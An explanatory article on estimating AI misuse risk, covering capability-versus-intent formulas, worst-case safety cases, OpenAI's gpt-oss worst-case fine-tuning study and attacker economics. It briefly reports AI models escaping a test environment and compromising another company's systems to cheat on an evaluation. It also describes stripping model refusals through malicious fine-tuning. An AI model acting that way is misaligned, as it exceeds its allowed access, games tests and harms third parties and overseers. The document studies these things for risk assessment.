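# Capability-ceiling and intent-based methods for estimating AI misuse risk

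## Capability, intent and the size of a threat

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to defraud people, break into computer networks or build a weapon. Developers and governments try to estimate how much harm misuse could do because they have to decide which models to release, which safeguards to add and which defences to fund. They took most of their concepts from older fields that deal with hostile people, especially military intelligence, counter-terrorism and emergency planning, and inherited a disagreement about where an estimate should begin. Capability-first methods begin with the most that someone could do with an AI system, and assume intent or leave it for later, while intent-based methods begin with what people would choose to do, given their aims, costs, risks and alternatives.

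The disagreement begins with how much the risk of an attack rises when a model passes a dangerous-capability test. A model passes such a test when it completes, or helps a person complete, a task that is a step toward serious harm.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports a study in which non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those using a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. An analyst who works from capability would conclude that a barrier has weakened for a very large group of people, and would want safeguards unless another barrier demonstrably holds. An analyst who works from intent would ask how many of those people want to release a virus and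 would choose it over a simpler weapon. If almost none would, this analyst would conclude that the risk has barely increased.

CSIS also reports a trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. This gives some reason to think that someone with a written protocol would still be far from producing a pathogen, though a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and the models have since improved. The result concerns only capability and does not indicate how many people would want to try.

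### The basic terms

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might misuse AI. Analysts class threat actors by skill, money, organisation and time, because what an actor can do with an AI system depends on both the actor and the system. CSIS describes this using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, materials, staff and access the actor can use to reach it. A state starts with most of its ladder built and a novice with almost none, so a model that adds the same few rungs to both may bring the state to the gate but leave the novice far below it. A gate's height measures how difficult an outcome is to achieve, not how harmful it is, and some very harmful acts are easy.

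The capability ceiling is the most harm a given actor could cause, or the hardest harmful task it could complete, by trying its best with a given AI system. Uplift is how much better the actor performs with AI than without it. A novice may gain a great deal of uplift and still have a low ceiling, while a state laboratory may have a very high ceiling to which AI has added little.

Intent covers an actor's aims and whether it would act on them. Its measurable part is willingness, the probability that an actor would attempt an attack in a given period if able. Without the condition "if able", willingness would include capability, and an analyst would count capability twice. Payoff is what the attacker gains by its own standards, whether money, political effect or destruction. Opportunity is the access, materials and timing that let an able and willing actor go ahead. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking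 Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, found that writers on the subject regularly add opportunity and the target's vulnerability, but only as supplements to capability and intent. Detectives use a similar trio of means, motive and opportunity, but Vandepeer points out that they mostly use it to find a suspect after the event, whereas a threat assessor has to judge an event that may never happen.

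These definitions also exclude some harm done by AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, during an internal cyber evaluation, had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that would help them cheat. No person had set out to harm Hugging Face, so this was not misuse, although the same capability would be useful to a criminal.

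CSIS proposes that evaluators measure six things, including the capabilities an actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes and the physical constraints that remain. The six do not include the actor's wish to cause harm. Someone who followed the proposal in full would know how far each kind of actor is from overcoming each obstacle, but would still have to find out elsewhere how many are trying to do so.

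### Singer's formula

J. David Singer, an American political scientist, put capability and intent into one expression in 1958, in a paper called *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

*Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent*

Singer's paper expressed the idea as an equation that remained in use, but the idea is older. Vandepeer finds it in a 1936 book on combat intelligence by Edwin Schwien and in American and British assessments of the Soviet Union from the late 1940s.

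When capability and intent are multiplied, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero", as the intelligence scholar Richard Betts puts it in a passage Vandepeer quotes. Adding them instead would make a close ally with a large nuclear arsenal a considerable threat, and no defence ministry plans that way. A threat can therefore be removed by eliminating either capability or intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* notes that Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to address capability, by handing weapons over to the United Nations. In her account, the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. This overstates the change, because the warheads outlasted the state that built them and a later government could form intentions of its own, a possibility that continues to worry people who prefer to plan on capability.

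Multiplication also makes the effect of a change in one factor depend on the size of the other. If threat is capability times intent (*T = C × I*), one more unit of capability adds *I* units of threat, which is a lot when the actor is bent on attack and almost nothing when it is indifferent. This is why the two analysts can accept the same formula and test result but answer the question about the test differently. One treats *I* as positive but unknown, and so focuses on the rise in *C*. The other holds that *I* is tiny for nearly everyone who gained the new capability, so the product barely changes.

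Singer's equation defines perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent, but Greenhough recalls that defence analysts pass it on as "threat = capability × intent". The shorter version makes it easy to forget that both factors are estimates, and that wrongly estimating intent as zero makes the estimated threat zero, however large the capability. Intent also has no natural scale, and Vandepeer says that analysts use the formula as a frame for thinking and do not calculate with it. Finally, the factors may not be independent. Groups acquire means because they already have an aim, and a new means may tempt people who had never considered an attack. Where that happens, a model that raises capability also raises intent, and the threat grows faster than either factor.

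Vandepeer's main objection is that the approach is too simple for terrorist groups and individuals. Intelligence agencies developed it for states, which are few, identifiable and under constant watch, and then applied it almost unchanged to these other threats. Some writers have tried to fix it by adding factors. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, multiplies capability and intent by the adversary's authority to strike a specific target with a particular kind of attack. He takes this authority to depend heavily on the adversary's culture and constituencies. Such a factor helps with an organisation like al-Qaeda, but less with AI misuse, where many of the possible attackers are private individuals unknown to any agency. For them, intent has to be defined statistically, as the share of a population that would try.

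### What an enemy can do and what it is likely to do

Military staffs argued for decades over whether to base their plans on an enemy's capabilities or its intentions. The argument for capabilities is that they are easier to observe, because an army or a fleet takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas a government can change its intentions overnight and lie about them. A commander who prepares for everything the enemy can do will not be ruined by a wrong guess about what it wants. The argument for intentions is that an enemy can usually do far more than anyone can guard against. A staff that prepares for all of it spreads its forces thin and may alarm a neighbour into arming.

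Intelligence practice has shifted between assessing capability and assessing intent. The historian Michael Goodman, cited by Vandepeer, describes British intelligence before the Second World War as a military discipline concerned only with enemy capabilities, an outlook that began to soften only from the mid-1920s. During the Cold War, assessing both capability and intent became routine. After it ended, Tritten (1993) argued in *Non-Traditional Forms of Intelligence* that reviewing what potential enemies could do should again take priority, because threats had become so varied and changed so quickly that the usual attempts to determine intentions might no longer work.

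International relations scholars also disagree about how to judge threats when intentions are uncertain. Tang argues in *Fear in International Politics* that there are only two basic positions. Offensive realists, who think that states can never safely trust one another, say that a state should assume the worst about others' intentions, and their opponents deny that it always must. According to Tang, neither position follows from the other premises of its theory, so each is a separate premise. If he is right, better measurement of capability will never resolve the disagreement. The gap may be narrower for AI misuse, because researchers can at least partly study what proportion of people capable of an attack go on to carry one out.

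The old argument for assessing threats by capability is also somewhat weaker when applied to AI. It relied on capability being slow to change and easy to observe. A new model can give millions of people a skill on the day it is released, and outsiders learn what it can do only through tests, whose results depend on how hard the testers tried.

### Four kinds of answer

People who disagree about misuse risk often cite different kinds of numbers. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose that, for one type of attack over the next two years, there is a 97% chance that nobody succeeds, a 2.5% chance of an attack that kills 10 people, a 0.4% chance of one that kills 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 100,000, the most that any attacker could kill.

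| Kind of answer | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | What is the most that could happen? | 100,000 deaths |
| Reasonable worst case | What is the worst that is plausible enough to plan for? | 1,000 deaths, if planners set the 0.1% case aside |
| Expected value | What is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability? | About 104 deaths |
| Forecast | What will happen, and how probable is it? | Probably no successful attack; a 3% chance of at least one |

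All four answers are correct and rest on the same facts. The expected value of 104 deaths matches no outcome that could occur, and about 100 of those deaths come from the case that the reasonable worst case leaves out.

A capability ceiling belongs in the top row, but it limits only what one actor can do with one system, not the total harm from many actors. Ten thousand frauds, each with a low ceiling, can cause more harm than a single major attack.

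The reasonable worst case is the least familiar of the four, and British emergency planners have developed it most fully. They use it throughout the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asks the department responsible for each risk to describe a "challenging yet plausible" scenario, so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The scenario is not an upper bound. For a future pandemic, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes that half the population falls ill, but adds that the true share could be higher. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, calls such scenarios "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

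Each scenario then receives two scores from 1 to 5, one for impact and one for the likelihood that it occurs at least once in the period. A likelihood of only 25% is enough for the top score. For malicious risks, assessors combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The register thus uses capability and intent differently, basing the impact score on a plausible attack and using intent to help estimate its likelihood. Assessors judge malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and all others over five. If the yearly chance stays constant, 5% over two years amounts to about 12% over five, so an attack and a flood with the same likelihood score are not equally frequent.

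### Expected harm

An expected value for misuse needs more than Singer's two factors. In its simplest form, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success:

*H = N × p × D*

Here *N* is the expected number of attempts in a stated period, *p* the probability that each one succeeds and *D* the average harm from a successful attempt. Singer's equation resembles the standard risk formula, probability times impact, less closely than Greenhough suggests, because capability can affect *N*, *p* and *D*. More capable attackers succeed more often, which raises *p*, and may do more damage, which raises *D*. They may also try more often, which raises *N*, since people seldom attempt what they expect to fail at.

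*Danger Zone*, a survey of terrorism-risk methods from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites research on nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. The larger and more experienced groups killed more people because they attacked more often, while the severity of a single attack did not depend on size or experience. In the formula, these groups had a higher *N* but not a higher *D*. Size and experience are rough stand-ins for capability, and none of these groups had modern AI. Still, the finding is a reason to look for the effect of capability in the number of attacks as well as in the size of the worst one.

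*Danger Zone* still urges caution about such products. They are easy to build and explain, which makes it easy to overlook that the probability is often an analyst's best guess. The article therefore favours Bayesian methods, in which the analyst states the guess openly as a starting probability and revises it as evidence arrives. It also uses a stricter definition from statistics, in which risk is the average loss from a chosen action. By that definition, a model has a separate misuse risk for each action, such as releasing it openly, releasing it with safeguards or holding it back.

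Four positions on misuse risk differ over which factor in the product to trust most. Those who take the capability-first position doubt that anyone can know *N* in advance, so they measure the most that a plausible attacker could achieve and match safeguards to that. Those who take the intent-based position start from the fact that many people could do serious harm but few try, and they give a capability less weight when using it would be costly, dangerous or unlikely to achieve much. Expected-harm modelers estimate every factor, preferably with a range, and multiply the estimates. A fourth group starts with observed misuse of AI systems and wants separate evidence for any harm that goes beyond it.

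## The case for bounding misuse by capability

Before releasing an AI model, a developer can spend weeks testing what it can do, but it cannot study most of the model's future users because they have not signed up yet. Their intentions, like those of rival governments, can also be hidden and can change. Capability is therefore the only factor in Singer's formula that the developer can measure before release. If the worst that any plausible attacker could do with the model is tolerable, the developer can release it without knowing who the attackers are or how many exist.

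The case is strongest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can respond to misjudging its users by closing accounts, tightening filters or withdrawing the model. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, accepts that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from such a model, but treats highly motivated users as a concern. It takes only one of them to post a stripped version for everyone else. A developer that relied on users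 having little intent to cause harm would have to be right about everyone who might obtain the weights, for as long as copies exist.

Mistakes about intent are also harder to correct when the harm is very large. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries improved their safety by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harms leave little chance to do so. An analyst who underestimates the number of people willing to release a pathogen may find out only after a catastrophe, whereas an underestimate of the number of fraudsters will soon become apparent and can be revised.

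### From an attacker to a ceiling

The method starts with a particular attacker and its resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk model as a combination of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In its main example, a person without technical training uses an AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.

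The tester then removes the model's refusals. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, and a model that declines to answer scores zero however much it knows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on one set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained away the refusals and gave the model more practice in biology, it scored above their estimate for human experts.

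The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. It includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, extra computing time and fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen kind of task. Goemans and colleagues propose matching this effort to the attacker. A modest effort may be enough when the attacker is a novice, but testers should use the best known techniques on a model that a state might misuse, and continue until more work brings little improvement. If they stop too early, the measured ceiling will be too low.

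Nobody can safely test a real attack, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for steps of the attack. In cybersecurity, these are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The most informative tasks correspond to the hardest steps that the attacker cannot avoid, because failure at any one of them stops the attack. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to start with the easiest ways of doing harm. The two rules are compatible because an attacker can choose the easiest route to harm, but that route is still at least as hard as its hardest step.

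Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker using the model would complete the three steps of one route with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 5%, and the two steps of another with probabilities of 40% and 30%. The first route cannot succeed more than 5% of the time, and the second cannot succeed more than 30% of the time. For an attacker who can try one route once, the ceiling is therefore 30%. In general:

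*P ≤ the maximum, over all routes, of the lowest q on each route*

Here *P* is the attacker's chance of success and *q* is the chance of completing a given step. A tester who had looked only at the first route would have put the ceiling at 5%. Testers can make this mistake even when they try to start with the easiest route, because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for language models, and vice versa. Ranking routes by human difficulty may therefore give the wrong order for a person with an AI system.

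Finally, the tester has to translate scores into a statement about harm. Goemans and colleagues do this by comparing the assisted attacker with the next class of attacker working unaided. If a non-expert with the AI system still performs worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", they conclude that the system does not raise non-experts to the apprentice class. The most harm a non-expert could do then stays below what an apprentice can already do. The comparison needs good data on how real apprentices perform, which are scarce. Goemans and colleagues add that volunteers in a study may differ from real attackers in their motives and practical constraints.

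### Which attacker to assume

The result depends heavily on which attacker the developer assumes, and developers often describe that attacker vaguely. Zhang collected the descriptions in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. The most specific came from Magic, a coding-model company, which described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some named a type of harm without describing who might cause it. Two developers could therefore report the same result for the same danger after testing against very different attackers.

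Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, before they run any tests. The table gives the lowest and highest tier of each attribute, with the scores of two invented attackers Zhang uses as examples, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a five-person criminal group that breaks into computers for money.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
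|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts through existing interfaces | Breakthroughs that redefine the field | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
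| Money | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Many policies would call both attackers "moderately capable", but the researcher already knows the subject and would mostly want help with planning, while the criminals would want knowledge about their targets. Zhang concludes that a developer worried about the researcher should test planning with participants who have expertise, and that one worried about the criminals should test whether the model supplies missing knowledge. The tiers are not yet easy to apply consistently. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer products, but assigns this attacker to a tier whose members run their own models.

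The money tiers have some grounding in past attacks. Zhang cites an analysis of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent. The record has few cases at the expensive end, where a mistaken limit would matter most.

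An older scale comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which in 2024 defined five levels of "operational capacity" for people who might steal a model's weights. As Zhang summarises them, the levels are amateurs; lone professionals; criminal syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading cyber powers; and top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers. A lone professional, at the second level, has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Because each level combines money, skill and time, the scale is quick to use but hard to apply to an attacker such as Zhang's researcher, who has plenty of time and knowledge but almost no money. RAND also designed the levels for theft, and someone who is good at stealing a model may not know how to misuse it.

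Nuclear security offers a precedent for specifying an attacker's capabilities in advance. Regulators write a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, including their training, weapons, vehicles and help from insiders. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat for power plants and keeps the details secret. A plant's operator has to show, partly through mock assaults, that its guards could stop such an attack, but does not have to estimate how likely one is.

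The design basis threat, however, is weaker than the worst attacker imaginable. When the commission revised its rule in 2007, it left out attacks by aircraft, reasoning that other federal bodies, including the military, were responsible for stopping them. The commission also draws on intelligence about what real groups have done and might do. The regulator therefore still judges intent when it chooses which attacker operators must defend against, but the operators do not have to repeat that judgment. AI developers have no common regulator to make this choice, so each company makes it for itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

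### The inability argument

A developer that finds a low ceiling can offer it as a reason to release the model. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful task even when tested at its best. It is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the inability argument for AI in general, and Goemans and colleagues developed it for cyberattacks later that year. In the general version, it has six premises:

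1. Testers have identified strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them.
2. A system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
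6. The testers are competitive enough with users and with the AI system at finding harmful strategies.

*Conclusion: the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.*

Test results directly support only the third premise. A few successful runs are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failed runs show that it lacks the ability only if the tasks were good and the testers drew out the model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety. If a model also fails much easier versions of a task, moderate errors in the other premises will not overturn the conclusion. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model so weak that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues also recommend outside review, because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to choose tasks that the model fails.

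The fifth premise causes the most trouble for open-weight models. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could keep testing a model's abilities after release, but this helps only if they can withdraw the model when the results change. Goemans and colleagues face the same problem with new kinds of cyberattack, which nobody can test for in advance. They propose monitoring for such attacks and taking the system offline if necessary, but acknowledge that monitoring may not catch misuse of an open model in time. Developers of open-weight models have to rely on forecasts and a wide safety margin instead.

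Inability arguments will also become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate them as potentially strong evidence but expect them to fail for very capable systems, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reaches the same view and expects developers to turn to other arguments. One alternative is a control argument, in which the developer accepts that the model could do harm but argues that monitoring and other safeguards prevent it. Control arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure, so developers cannot use them for open-weight models. Once such a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has to either show that the harm would be tolerable for some other reason or withhold the weights.

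### OpenAI's worst-case study

The best-documented attempt to measure a ceiling before publishing a model's weights is Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with the model in August 2025. OpenAI's safety policy sets capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The unmodified gpt-oss was below High, but the researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could raise it to that level.

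They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million or more. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Zhang's scale puts such a project in the $1 million to $10 million tier, far above the cost of nearly all the European plots. If the model falls short for this attacker, it should also fall short for a poorer and less skilled one.

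The researchers then simulated an attacker, using a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a browser and a command line.

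They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology, they removed o3's refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to estimate marginal risk, the risk gpt-oss would add to what existing tools already allowed.

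Malicious fine-tuning considerably improved gpt-oss's performance in biology. On OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on one test, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. However, on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss did without the fine-tuning.

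The training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than a lack of cyber knowledge. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, such as when searching public code for flaws, but repeated failures on a live system could expose the attack.

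OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company published the weights. The conclusion rests partly on gpt-oss being generally no better than o3, which is itself below High. This reasoning is weaker in biology, where the trained version came close to o3 and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

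The estimate of the marginal risk from gpt-oss is probably too high, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models and so probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This error makes the estimate cautious for a single release, but they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models past a dangerous level even if no single release appears to add much. They therefore recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk.

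METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to better elicitation and additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR therefore examined how thoroughly OpenAI had looked for dangerous abilities, not whether it should publish the weights. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2026) later assessed a Meta model for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

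The cyber results are already out of date for leading models. CSIS cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved through a real company's systems. Developers are also finding it harder to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities in biology. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Their method would still be useful then, but it would give developers a reason to withhold a model rather than release it.

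### Ceilings on scale

Tests of this kind measure how hard a task an attacker can manage. Goemans and colleagues note that their approach also needs to cover attacks that become larger or more frequent without becoming more sophisticated. Spam, fraud and propaganda are mostly of this type, because people could do all of them before AI and a model mainly makes them cheaper. For such misuse, an analyst can calculate a ceiling from the attacker's budget:

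*N = min(B/c, K)*

*N* is the largest number of units, such as messages or posts, that the attacker can produce. (In the formula for expected harm, *N* meant the number of attempts.) *B* is the budget, and *c* is the full cost of one unit, including everything it needs to reach its target. *K* is the number of units allowed by the scarcest input that money cannot buy. *N* is the lower of *B*/*c* and *K*.

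In an example with invented numbers, an influence operation has a budget of $1 million, and AI-written text costs $0.001 per post. An analyst who considered only the model would put the ceiling at a billion posts. But each post also has to come from an account, and buying and maintaining accounts costs $0.005 per post. The full cost is then $0.006 per post, which lowers the ceiling to about 167 million posts, one-sixth of the first figure. This calculation does not estimate how many posts the operator would choose to make.

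If a human writer charges $0.50 per post, the full cost without AI is $0.505 per post and the ceiling is about 2 million posts. By the same calculation as before, the uplift from AI is roughly 84-fold. Further improvements in the model would add little, because even free text would raise the ceiling only to 200 million. Accounts are now the main cost, and a platform that doubled their price would lower the ceiling to about 91 million.

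*K* applies when spending more no longer helps. CSIS observes that AI can produce propaganda in bulk but does not supply the audience that propaganda needs to have political influence. If the operator could get only 50 million posts past the platforms' moderators, whatever it spent, *K* and the ceiling would both be 50 million. Analysts rarely know *K* well. If they have no evidence for a limit, they should leave *K* out and keep the figure of 167 million.

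To be a true upper bound, the calculation has to use the lowest plausible cost and the highest plausible *K*. An attacker who paid less than the average cost could exceed a bound based on that average. If an operator could get accounts for $0.001 per post, the ceiling would be 500 million posts, including the many that nobody would read. To bound harm, an analyst would also need an upper limit on the harm each post could do.

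## The case for discounting by cost, intent and payoff

The operator in the last example could afford about 167 million posts, but long before the budget ran out, another thousand posts might bring in less than they cost. Intent-based methods start from this gap between what attackers could do and what would be worth doing.

The main evidence for such a gap is how little of the possible harm takes place. Almost any adult could kill someone with a car, and very few try. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of cybercrime, begins with a similar puzzle: close to two billion people then used the internet, many of them careless about basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to fall victim each year. Governments show the same restraint. The handful of states with the strongest hacking forces could probably have released a data-destroying worm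 in any year since the late 1990s, but only Russia appears to have done so, in 2017.

### The attacker's condition

An attacker who weighs gains against losses will go ahead only if the expected payoff exceeds everything the attack costs, including what the attacker gives up by not doing something else:

*p × V > c + s × F + A*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the payoff and *c* is the cost of the attempt. *s* is the chance of punishment, and *F* is how bad the punishment would be for the attacker. *A* is the value of the attacker's best alternative, after accounting for its costs and risks.

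Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal has a 10% chance of extorting $500,000 from a company, so the attempt brings in $50,000 on average. It costs $15,000 and carries a 2% chance of a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid, which adds another $20,000 to the cost. The expected gain is therefore $15,000. If the criminal could clear $25,000 from ordinary fraud in the same few weeks, they would choose fraud, even though they are able to attack the company.

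Suppose an AI system doubles the chance of success to 20%. Extortion then leaves $65,000, more than fraud does. But the same system may also help with fraud, and if it raises the profit from fraud to $70,000, the criminal has no reason to switch. A test of uplift on a single harmful task therefore cannot show whether attackers would take up that task, because their choice also depends on how the system affects their other options.

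The attacker's payoff may be far less than what victims lose. A thief who does $1 billion of damage to steal $250,000 gains only the $250,000, and will drop the plan for anything that pays better. For someone who wants destruction for its own sake, the payoff rises with the damage, and prison may not deter someone who expects to die. Discounting by cost and payoff therefore lowers the risk estimate a lot for people who want money, but perhaps hardly at all for the few who want mass casualties.

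### Why many easy targets go unattacked

Someone with a determined personal enemy should try to block every possible attack, because the enemy will use whichever one still works. Security engineers often apply the same reasoning to defenders in general. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines what would follow if it held for everyone on the internet. If every weakness attracted an attacker, most users would suffer harm each year, and most appear not to.

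Their explanation is that an attacker who targets many people has to make a profit on average across all of them. Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. Anyone who learns the name can empty the account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 uses their dog's name as a password, each of these accounts holds $2,000, and finding out a dog's name takes $5 of effort. An attacker who tries a million customers spends $5 million to collect $2 million from 1,000 accounts. Attacking only those 1,000 customers would be profitable, but the attacker has no cheap way to identify them. They stay safe despite their weak passwords because they are rare and hard to pick out.

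*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* draws a related distinction between scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many users they reach, and targeted attacks, which take additional effort for each user. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, a targeted attacker can compete only by choosing victims worth much more than average. This requires wealth to be concentrated among a few people and outsiders to be able to see who has it. Without both conditions, most people are not worth targeting individually.

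These arguments assume that attackers respond to incentives, and real attackers might not. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, tested a version of them against records of two million attack signatures. The paper assumed that writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, has a large one-off cost. It predicted that attackers who go for volume should therefore mostly exploit a single flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to use, and be slow to take up new ones. The records matched all three predictions. They include only detected attacks, and the result covers mass attackers, not spies or saboteurs. But for the attackers Florêncio and Herley had in mind, it is good evidence that cost restrains people who could do more.

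The attacker's restraint depends on what the attack costs. If finding out a dog's name cost $1 instead of $5, the attacker's $3 million loss would become a $1 million profit, even though customers would be no more careless and the most the attacker could steal would still be $2 million.

### A model of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to include willingness in an estimate of AI misuse. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. Two such attacks in 2017 were probably among the costliest cyberattacks ever. WannaCry, which the United States has blamed on North Korea, did about $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine,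 did about $10 billion.

Both worms relied on tools that the US National Security Agency had built for itself and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both attacks took place within about two months of the leak. No comparable worm had appeared for years before, and none has appeared since. Halstead and Righetti infer that such worms are rare because "elite exploits" are scarce. They define an elite exploit as one that works on more than ten million systems, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no mistake by the victim. They then ask how much more damage worms would do if AI let many more people write such exploits.

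Their model sorts threat actors into five classes, using RAND's levels of operational capacity. For each class, they multiply capability by willingness to get the chance of an attack in a given year. They then combine the classes and multiply by the damage:

*pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ*

*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

*Expected damage = P × D*

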